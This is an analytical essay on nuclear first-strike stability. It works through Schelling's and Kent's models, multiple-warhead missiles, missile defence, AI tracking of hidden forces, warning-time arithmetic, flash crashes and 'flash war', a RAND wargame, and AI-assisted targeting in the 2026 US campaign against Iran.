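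The estimate p depends largely on politics. If each government puts the chance of attack at one in a thousand in ordinary times and at 40% in a crisis, a threshold of 0.3 is dangerous only in the crisis. A state that waits can also suffer losses even if no nuclear attack comes, as Wohlstetter pointed out when he called deterrence a matter of comparative risks. If it expects to lose Q in that case, perhaps because it is losing a conventional war, its expected loss from waiting is pS + (1 − p)Q and the threshold becomes (F − Q)/(S − Q). With F = 30, S = 100 and Q = 20, the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.125.

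### How one side's fear affects the other's

Each government's estimate of p depends partly on what it thinks the other's estimate is. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply, so that a small chance of attack grew into a large one only because each side feared the other's fear.

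He found that, for players who calculate, the danger of attack either stays where it began or becomes a certainty. He gave each player a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality or by mistake. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. With these values, both players hold back as long as neither one's probability of a mistaken attack exceeds 0.5. If the probability is 0.2 on each side, it stays at 0.2. If it is 0.8 on one side, the other side must attack to forestall it, the first side knows this, and both attack at once.

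Schelling's numbers also show that the F/S rule is a simplification. Compared with peace, a player loses 0.5 by launching a successful surprise attack and 1.5 by suffering one, so the rule would put the threshold at one-third. Schelling's threshold is one-half because he allowed for both sides attacking at once, in which case a player that strikes loses 1 instead of 0.5. The simple rule therefore exaggerates the temptation to strike when the rival's missiles may already be on their way.

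The multiplier also operates in warning systems. Operators who demand less evidence before they respond will miss fewer real attacks, but they will also respond to more false alarms. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has good reason to lower its standard of evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices and does the same. Each step is rational, yet both sides end up worse off than if they had both kept a strict standard. Even a better sensor may not help, since Schelling thought some improvements would lead the two sides to accept more false alarms.

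### Kent's index of first-strike stability

In the late 1980s Kent, with his RAND assistants Randall DeValk and David Thaler, tried to put a number on the part of the problem that depends on forces. He defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(enemy))

Each D is the fraction of a country's "value" that the war destroys, counting its people, war industry, leadership and some of its forces. The second term treats a failure to damage the enemy as a smaller kind of loss, and the weight of 0.3 was Kent's own judgement. If each side destroys 70% of the other, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.09 = 0.79. With C₁ as the cost of going first and C₂ as the cost of going second, the index is

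(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

Each ratio corresponds to F/S, so the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. It runs from 0, the least stable, to 1. Two thresholds of 0.9 give 0.81, and two of 0.3 give 0.09. Kent used it mainly to compare one set of forces with another. He deliberately left out p because he did not believe anyone could quantify stress, bad information or misjudged intentions. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, his RAND colleague Davis (1989) approached these factors by modelling how leaders reason.

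Analysts who use different formulas can disagree about whether two forces are stable, even before either side adds a new weapon. Suppose one side loses 30 if it strikes first (F) and 100 if it strikes second (S), while the other loses 100 either way. Kent's method gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is fairly unstable. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of teaching notes, measures instability by multiplying the two differences between S and F, which gives 70 × 0 = 0, or perfect stability. The notes treat the danger as mutual, so their measure falls to zero when one side gains nothing by striking first, whereas Kent's index shows instability even if only one side would gain.

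Some of Kent's results contradicted common opinion. Sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons early in a crisis improved the index because the enemy then had less to gain by attacking. The index does not measure whether the same steps would frighten the enemy into expecting an attack. Arms cuts could reduce stability if they removed submarines without keeping a larger share of the remainder at sea. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that the type and posture of forces affected stability more than their overall numbers.

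Kent's work on missile defence, prompted by President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, contains the clearest reversal. He and DeValk assumed that each superpower had a shield that could stop 3,800 warheads, and worked out what would happen if either struck first. The figures cover only ballistic missiles.

| | United States strikes first | Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Striker's warheads suited to destroying silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
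| Of these, warheads that penetrate the victim's shield | 0 | 1,200 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Retaliating warheads that penetrate the striker's shield | 3,200 | 0 |

The two shields are identical, but the Soviet Union escapes missile retaliation if it strikes first, whereas the United States gains very little by doing so.

Kent and Thaler later calculated the index for the forces of about 1989 with many combinations of missile defences. Stability was fairly high when neither side had defences, when only one side had strong ones, and when both did. It was lower at intermediate levels, when American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defences about 2,000 to 5,000. These results rule out the intrinsic claim about missile defence but not the tendency claim, because two countries that set out to build strong defences could easily spend years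 at the unstable intermediate levels.

### The argument for the system claim

The reasoning behind the system claim has four premises.

1. A capability can weaken first-strike stability only by lowering some state's threshold for striking or by raising its estimate that a rival will attack.
2. The threshold depends on both sides' forces and on what each side expects from peace.
3. The estimate depends on politics, warning systems and each side's beliefs about the other.
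4. For any given capability, some realistic combination of these things makes its effect harmful, and another makes it harmless or helpful.

If all four premises are true, nobody can tell whether a capability is destabilising without knowing where it will be deployed. But the first three establish only that the size of the effect varies. A weapon might lower F a lot against one rival and only slightly against another without ever raising it, and the intrinsic claim would still be true. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which nobody can prove for all capabilities at once. It holds for missile defence but may not hold for other capabilities.

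The most likely exceptions are weapons useful mainly for striking first. Schelling described two kinds. One is too exposed to survive an enemy's first strike, and the other is so specialised in destroying forces before launch that it loses most of its use once the enemy has fired. He contrasted both with an inaccurate, well-hidden weapon that can kill a population but cannot harm the other side's missiles, and he thought most weapons fell in between. It is hard to think of a rivalry in which a pure strike-first weapon would make both sides calmer. It would threaten a country whose missiles sit in silos, but it might not be destabilising against a rival whose whole deterrent was at sea and undetectable, so it cannot be assumed to be destabilising in every system.

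Carl Builder, another RAND analyst, defended such weapons in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (1978). He questioned the common belief that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces is inherently destabilising. He argued that the United States needed a credible first-strike option more than the Soviet Union did, because the two countries differed in their vital interests and conventional strength. The option might well have discouraged a Soviet attack on American allies, which would have increased stability in the broad sense. But Kent acknowledged that protecting allies in this way conflicted with first-strike stability, and Builder's argument does not show that such weapons would ease the pressure to shoot first once a crisis had begun.

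Even if the system claim is true, it matters little in practice when a capability's effect hardly ever reverses. If a capability does harm in 95 of 100 plausible rivalries, a defence minister can reasonably treat it as destabilising. But somebody has to examine those rivalries to establish this, and writers who call a technology destabilising seldom do.

The claim that a capability's effect on stability depends on the system can also be put in a form that no evidence could disprove. The Chinese scholar Cai argues in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that AI's influence on strategic stability depends on three conditions: the openness of the strategic environment, "instrumental rationalism" in strategic thought, and the expansion of the factors that affect stability. Cai is surely right that the influence is conditional, but it is difficult to imagine a modern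 rivalry that clearly fails to meet these conditions, which makes the argument difficult to test. Kent and Thaler's result is easier to test because they named the sizes of shield at which stability should fall, so someone with better data about the forces could show that they were wrong.

The most serious objection is that a capability may change the system around it. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that states may respond to a new threat to their nuclear forces with launch on warning or pre-delegation. An analyst who assumed that nuclear postures stay the same would miss this harm. Wohlstetter's method already requires analysts to include the adversary's response, but many discussions of new weapons leave it out. One threatened state may prepare to launch its missiles sooner, while another buys submarines and becomes harder to attack. If most states prepare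 to launch sooner, that is evidence for the tendency claim.

### Offence, defence and politics

Offence–defence theory is the best-known attempt to explain war by the character of weapons. In his 1978 version, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and that states fear each other more when they cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The standard example is 1914, when European general staffs believed that the side that mobilised and attacked first would have the advantage. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether mobilisation plans caused the First World War (Foreign Affairs, 2024).

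Critics of the theory object that few weapons are purely offensive or defensive. A tank can lead an invasion or a counter-attack. Nuclear weapons are even harder to classify because they reverse some of the usual labels. Schelling considered a missile that could hurt only people "profoundly defensive" because it gave its owner no reason to shoot first. In Kent's table, a shield over cities rewards the Soviet Union for attacking, though it sounds defensive.

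The offence–defence balance can also depend on how much both sides invest. In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack, in which extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. If they are right, it makes little sense to call a technology "offensive" unless we know how much of it the two sides have.

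Other critics doubt that weapons drive events at all. Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, replies that Schelling and his colleagues often took a simplistic view of the past, in which war plans and the balance of weapons had caused wars that nobody wanted.

Caitlin Talmadge examined a similar doubt using three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). Her findings largely cast doubt on the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. She thinks it is more often an intervening variable, which links some other cause to escalation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* explains that, on her account, a technology may be necessary for escalation in some cases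 without being an independent cause.

This is good evidence that technology is not a sufficient cause of escalation, but it may still be a necessary one. If an escalation required a particular weapon, removing that weapon would have prevented it, even if the motive was political. Governments may also find it easier to remove a missile than to end a rivalry. Three selected cases cannot show how often a type of weapon does harm, so they leave the tendency claim open. Talmadge gives military hardware a large role in her work on China. She argues that a conventional war could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and that this threat, combined with how Chinese leaders perceive events in wartime, could push them towards limited nuclear use.

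The political scientist Matthew Kroenig goes further, arguing that new technologies are destabilising because of the ambitions of states. He worries most about Russia and China, which he sees as intent on disrupting or displacing the American-led order. Cai instead blames the United States, describing its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 as a threat to the nuclear balance. Their disagreement shows how p can rise on both sides at once, since each country's analysts think the other is more likely to start trouble.

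A weapon that performs badly might still help to start a war if leaders overestimate it. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a study of the war in Ukraine, argues that emerging technologies gave Russia mistaken confidence in its own superiority.

### Missiles with several warheads

Missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target, are among the best candidates for an intrinsically destabilising weapon. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be confident of destroying it, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five similar missiles, which carry fifty warheads between them.

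The effect is clearest with two equal forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, the figure Kent assumed for the best Soviet warheads. Two warheads aimed at the same silo then have a 91% chance of destroying it. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can aim two at each of the 100 silos by firing only 20 missiles. The victim is left with about nine missiles, or 90 warheads, while the attacker still has 800 warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all its missiles to aim two warheads at each of 50 silos. The victim then keeps about 54 missiles and the attacker has none.

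This was a realistic worry. A table in the RAND memoir lists 308 Soviet SS-18 missiles, each with ten warheads, in mid-1983. About 200 of them carried enough warheads to target each of 1,000 American silos twice.

An attacker cannot target the same warheads on a submarine it cannot find, so its F stays high. The United States and Russia made this distinction between land and sea in START II, signed in January 1993. The treaty would have banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead while allowing them on submarines. It never took effect, and Russia renounced it in June 2002, after the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

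Warheads moved to sea can still threaten the other side's silos if they are accurate enough. Submarines are also hidden only while on patrol. Kent ranked submarines in port as the most rewarding targets of all, so a navy that kept most of its boats there would lose much of the benefit of moving warheads to sea.

A defender of the intrinsic claim could narrow it to multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos. The narrower claim is much stronger, but only because it includes the basing, which is part of the system. It also assumes an accurate enemy. If each warhead had only a 10% chance of destroying a silo, two aimed at the same silo would destroy it 19% of the time. A ten-warhead missile attacking five silos this way would destroy slightly less than one missile like itself on average, so the incentive to strike first would mostly disappear. Against a rival with a strong missile shield, extra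 warheads could even restore a threat of retaliation that the shield had removed. Still, the claim holds up well as a tendency claim about the period after both superpowers had acquired accurate missiles, when keeping multiple-warhead missiles in silos gave each side something to gain by striking first.

### AI that tracks mobile missiles and submarines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains how AI might help an attacker find forces that rely on hiding. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Navies could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to recognise a passing submarine. A state that lost confidence that its forces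 could stay hidden might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that this will work. After finding a launcher, an attacker must pass its position to a weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the launcher moves. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour, for example, can be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to five minutes reduces the area to about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but better tracking would still help only an attacker with a weapon fast enough to use it.

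The attacker must also find nearly all the launchers at the same time. If a country has 50 and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% it rises to about 61%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which would not hold if a decoy fooled the software everywhere. One surviving launcher may be enough to destroy a city, so F can stay high even when the tracking is very good.

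Submarines present other obstacles, because underwater drones have little room for power or equipment and signals travel poorly through water. Horowitz thinks that deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. He adds that the danger will grow if all these technologies improve faster than most experts expect. Both sets of arguments are forecasts, since there is almost no evidence yet to settle the matter.

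Tracking can also be reassuring. Schelling pointed out that a country that is not planning an attack benefits from letting its enemy see that. AI that reliably showed missiles sitting in their garrisons could lower p on both sides. But he also saw that continuous surveillance would reveal where the missiles were, and that the enemy might learn from it when they were least ready. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force. Whether tracking does more to reduce the fear of an attack or to make an attack easier depends heavily on whether the observer has weapons that can reach the targets in time.

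Schelling thought that the US Navy had to look for better ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but that everyone should hope there were none to find. That advice still makes sense for a large nuclear power. Such a power's tracking technology could do little harm to a rival with many submarines on patrol, but a great deal to one with a few dozen launchers on a small road network. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear states, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by risky automation because they are less confident that their weapons would survive.

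## Speed: when faster machines shorten decisions and when they lengthen them

The effect of a faster machine depends on which step it speeds up, and for which side. AI might let an attacker hit a mobile missile launcher in five minutes instead of thirty, which would help a state that wants to strike by giving the launcher less time to drive away. It could also let a warning network confirm an incoming missile in five minutes instead of ten, giving a president who wants to avoid a mistake five more minutes to think.

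### A time budget for a missile attack

When one nuclear power fires at another, sensors must detect the launch, and operators and their software must assess whether it is real and where the missiles are heading. A leader then decides what to do, and crews execute the order by launching their own weapons. The attacker's missiles are travelling all the while. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If a government wants to fire its own missiles before it loses them, the time left for the decision is

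decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − execution

In the next table, which is in minutes, the times for detection, assessment and execution are invented.

| | Detection | Assessment | Execution | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight | 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 30-minute flight, faster warning | 1 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| 15-minute flight | 2 | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| 15-minute flight, faster warning | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

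Faster warning adds five minutes of decision time whichever missile the attacker uses. Halving the flight time, perhaps by firing from a submarine near the coast, removes fifteen minutes. A government with slow warning would then have no time to decide, and faster warning would restore only five of the lost minutes.

Faster execution can also lengthen the decision. If crews could launch in two minutes instead of six, their leader could wait four minutes longer before deciding. But the same crews could launch a surprise attack with less visible preparation, which would give the rival less warning. Speeding up the decision itself doesn't add to the time available. Software that proposes a response in seconds helps a leader only if the leader spends the remaining minutes questioning the proposal.

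The time available to decide matters most to a state whose weapons would not survive an attack. A missile submarine on patrol can fire hours or days after the attack, so its government does not have to decide before the first warheads land. Bombers under positive control gave leaders some of the same freedom, because they could take off on a warning and still turn back.

Slow weapons can be destabilising too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo, then known as Status-6 and now as Poseidon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, Moscow and Washington might have to negotiate an end to a war while the torpedo was still on its way.

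### What a few more minutes can buy

Extra minutes are most useful if more evidence will arrive during them. Suppose that the chance of an enemy attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. On average it would give a false alarm about every three years, whereas a real attack would come about once in 2,700 years. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

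(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

That is only about 0.1%, even though the sensor is very good, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds start at one to a million and rise to about one to 1,010 after the first alarm. A second, independent alarm brings them close to one to one, a chance of about 50%. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the odds fall about a hundredfold.

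| Evidence | Calm period: attack starts at one in a million | Crisis: attack starts at one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, but the second sensor sees nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

In a crisis, leaders who think an attack has become a thousand times more likely will find one alarm about as convincing as two would have been in a calm period. They may be right to do so if the enemy really has become that much more dangerous, but if they are only more frightened, they will give an alarm that is probably false an even chance of being real.

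Suppose a satellite alarm puts the chance of attack at 0.1%, and a radar can check it 12 minutes after launch, raising the chance to 50% if it confirms the alarm or lowering it to 0.001% if it contradicts it. If the flight takes 30 minutes and the order takes six minutes to carry out, leaders have until minute 24 to give it, so they can wait for the radar. If the flight takes 15 minutes, they have to decide by minute 9, three minutes before the radar result, with only the satellite alarm to go on.

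Even two alarms leave a lot of doubt. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the Soviet officer who handled a false satellite warning in 1983 put the odds that it was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The arithmetic also holds only if the sensors fail independently. A second alarm is much weaker evidence if the same fault can trigger both.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the optimistic case for speed, arguing that if algorithms recognise a launch sooner, they can restore some of the time lost to faster missiles. Horowitz borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Earlier detection could give a leader time for System 2 thinking and so reduce the pressure to launch on a false warning.

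### The fear of losing quickly

Horowitz has also done much to develop the pessimistic case. His 2019 article on autonomous weapons is titled "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he considered how such weapons might affect arms races and deterrence by speeding up operations and reducing human control. He has since said that fighting at machine speed may help a country win a war sooner but may also make it lose sooner, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

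The argument, which he and his colleagues set out most fully in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, starts with conventional war. An autonomous aircraft might dodge air defences or outmanoeuvre a human pilot by reacting faster. If many systems gain such small advantages, a whole campaign may move faster than the other side can follow. Some Chinese scholars have described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. A government on the losing side might not see defeat coming until it was too late to act.

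If that government has nuclear weapons, it may fear losing them, or losing the ability to order their use, before it can decide whether to use them. It might respond by putting its forces on higher alert, adopting launch on warning, delegating launch authority to field commanders in advance or automating parts of the launch process. It might even plan to strike first. Each of these steps leaves less time to discover a mistake.

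Haste may also make the decision worse. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, the political scientist James Johnson worries less about biased machines than about the temptation to act with confidence when a situation calls for caution. Commanders who receive quick recommendations from software may find it harder to shape events, because the enemy's replies follow so closely on their own actions. He concludes that AI decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replace human critical thinking and intuition. A commander could instead use the same tools to test a hunch.

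The fear of losing quickly may also be exaggerated. Horowitz points out that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, often on short timetables, and that even a rapid defeat need not destroy a country's ability to retaliate. The risk is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because an attack on one can then disable the other. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a divide between scholars who expect escalation before humans can step in and those who expect better warning to give leaders more time. Both groups could be right, because the first is mostly thinking of machines that speed up attacks and responses, and the second of machines that speed up detection.

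### Speed or the vulnerable force

Suppose two countries face an enemy whose missiles can arrive in 15 minutes. One keeps all its weapons in silos that the enemy can destroy, and the other keeps enough on submarines at sea to retaliate. Only the country with the silos has a strong reason to adopt launch on warning. Since both face the same fast missiles, the exposed silos explain this difference, but they may not be the only cause of the danger.

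A slower attack would also reduce the danger. If the enemy had only bombers that took ten hours to arrive, the country with silos would have plenty of time to check a warning. It would have much less reason to fire early, even though its silos would be just as easy to destroy. The danger requires both a fast attack and a force that cannot survive one, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is the cause.

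Those who think speed is destabilising can reply, with good reason, that speed helped to create the vulnerability. A force that was safe when an attack took ten hours may become unsafe when an attack takes 15 minutes, even though its owner has changed nothing. Launch on warning would then be a response to speed.

This reply shows that speed puts pressure on a vulnerable state, but not how the state will respond. When ballistic missiles threatened to cut American warning time, Wohlstetter's team favoured shelters and movement, while some officers preferred launch on warning. China seems to be doing both. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building satellites and radars for a launch-on-warning posture, while also putting missiles on trucks and submarines. States may also have other motives for adopting launch on warning. Schwartz and Horowitz class such policies with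 other ways for leaders to limit their own choices so that an opponent takes a threat seriously.

The dangerous response is usually quicker and cheaper than the safer one. A government with working sensors can change its launch orders in days, whereas a new class of missile submarine can take well over a decade to design and build, and a poor country may never be able to afford one. This is a good reason to think that when faster weapons cut the warning time of a state with exposed forces, that state will probably become more dangerous for some years, even if it later finds a safer response. This does not apply to faster warning, which gives the same state more time.

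### The flash crash and tight coupling

Speed can also cause trouble when several automated systems respond to one another. The best-known example is the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start of the crash to a large trader selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The trader used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

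Other firms' computers, which could trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the first algorithm responded by selling faster. In one 14-second stretch, these high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the contract's price began to recover. Some shares kept falling for a while, and a few briefly sold for a cent.

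The sociologist Charles Perrow described this kind of failure in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. Tight coupling means that one event leads directly to the next with little slack, which Horowitz and colleagues explain as a lack of time, visibility and opportunity for people to intervene. The five-second pause worked because it restored some slack.

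The traders' computers had been just as fast the day before, when no crash occurred, so speed alone was not enough to cause one. A very large sale, nervous investors and an algorithm that ignored price also contributed.

Suppose two automated military systems respond to each other, and each response is 10% stronger than the last. After 60 such increases, the responses are about 300 times as strong. Governments have two months to notice and intervene if each response takes a day, but only one minute if each takes a second. If each response is instead 10% weaker than the last, almost nothing is left after 60 responses, and faster machines reach that point sooner. In this model, the rules of response determine whether the exchange escalates, and speed determines how long people have to stop it if it does.

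In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre used the flash crash to explain what he called a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict before their commanders can react. He pointed out that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading for everyone. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the flash war has become one of the standard warnings about AI in the literature on deterrence. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) write that such a conflict might begin when autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles react to each other unpredictably, or when a system responds automatically to a cyberattack.

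Physical limits slow wars more than markets, however. Ships take hours or days to move, aircraft have to refuel and rearm, and missiles run out, so a naval battle can't repeat itself thousands of times in a minute, no matter how quickly the software decides. Cyberattacks come closest to the speed of a market, and they could affect nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" an adversary's strategic military networks during a crisis. The exchange might be over in seconds, but leaders would then have to work out whether somebody had tried to disable their nuclear command.

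The effect of speed also depends heavily on whether one side or both automate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that faster reactions by one side might strengthen deterrence and give its leaders more time, but that the net effect could be harmful if both sides reacted at machine speed. An analyst who tested only one side's system could miss this risk.

No flash war has ever happened, so the argument depends on games and the comparison with markets. Even so, two states that connect automated weapons to each other's behaviour should agree in advance on a way to pause, because they will not have time to invent one.

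### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which RAND tried out some of these ideas. Players acted as governments in a future confrontation in East Asia that set the United States and its allies against China. Both sides had AI and autonomous systems, and players could decide how much freedom to give them.

The players used those settings to signal resolve. A government could give a system more freedom to act, much as it might move troops forward. But the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The RAND team added that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. In traditional deterrence, people try to understand other people. In the game, people also had to understand machines, and machines had to interpret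 both people and other machines.

The game shows one plausible way for fast machines to cause escalation, but it cannot show how likely this is. A different group of players might have chosen more cautious settings. The game also does not isolate the effect of speed, because the machines that acted quickly also acted without approval. Wong and colleagues recommended more games, with other scenarios and at both the operational and strategic levels. Their game also took place several years before armed forces used large language models in a major war, and the players had to imagine how future machines would behave.

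### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides evidence from real operations. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. After each strike, the Maven system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

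Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes a more specific comparison from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the earlier war with Iraq, and that this time one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 40 hours a week, each target got less than two and a half minutes on average. Other people may have spent longer checking the results. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figures were rough.

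On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but officials involved in it described some of the findings to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures showed that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

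The officials said that with Maven, much of the work on target lists took several minutes, where it had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag out-of-date information, though it is not clear why. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

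Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the site had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this account, the reviewers had time but relied on outdated information that others had failed to correct. Albergotti adds that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing satellite pictures or searching the internet.

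The two accounts can both be largely right. The error survived for years in a slow human system, and a hurried process then failed to catch it. A few more minutes with the same database entry would probably have achieved little. The reviewers needed independent evidence, which recent satellite pictures could have supplied, just as leaders with a single missile alarm need a second sensor. Mistakes of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

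After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to rule it out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Fast software can therefore help check targets if its owner wants it to. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. Witnesses at a September congressional hearing also warned that human approval alone may not amount to control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

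The campaign is good evidence of what an organisation may do with the time machines save. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, so planners used the time to prepare more strikes. Governments might do something similar with nuclear warning. If software cut assessment from eight minutes to four, officials might use the four minutes saved for something else, such as preparing a longer list of options for retaliation, and the leader would have no more time to decide than before.

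The US air campaign against Iran is much weaker evidence about how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. The United States chose when to attack and set the deadline its planners were hurrying to meet, but in a nuclear attack the flight time of the enemy's missiles would set the deadline. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so neither government risked losing its nuclear deterrent by waiting. And an air force that strikes thousands of targets can learn from its errors, if it looks for them, whereas missile-warning crews have never seen a real nuclear attack.

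The war should also reassure governments that expect AI to defeat them within days. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Yet in late November, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A large country can evidently survive a very fast bombing campaign, at least if no army invades.

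They may draw a different lesson from the first 24 hours, when the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed government that depends on a few people has reason to worry about such an attack, even if its army could fight on for months. North Korea had already responded to this fear in 2022 with a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, so the fear did not depend on seeing AI-assisted targeting used in Iran. But a faster attack would give leaders less time to escape and their successors less time to find out what had happened.

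## Autonomy: what changes when a machine acts without a person

North Korea's law calls for an automatic strike, but either a computer or an officer following orders written in advance could satisfy it. Autonomy depends on which steps a machine takes alone, and has little to do with its speed. An uncrewed submarine that trails a ship for three days and then sinks it without human approval is slow, but it takes the most important step by itself. The American system for sending out nuclear launch orders was fast, but it left the decision to a person. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a person had to activate the system, which then delivered the order to commanders in the field automatically.

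Delegating a step to a machine can remove a chance to catch an error, or commit a government to a threat that a person might abandon. Machines can also replace crews, so an attack on the machines kills nobody.

### Errors that a person might catch

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, showed five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he correctly reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. The software did not compare the alarm with what a sensible enemy would do.

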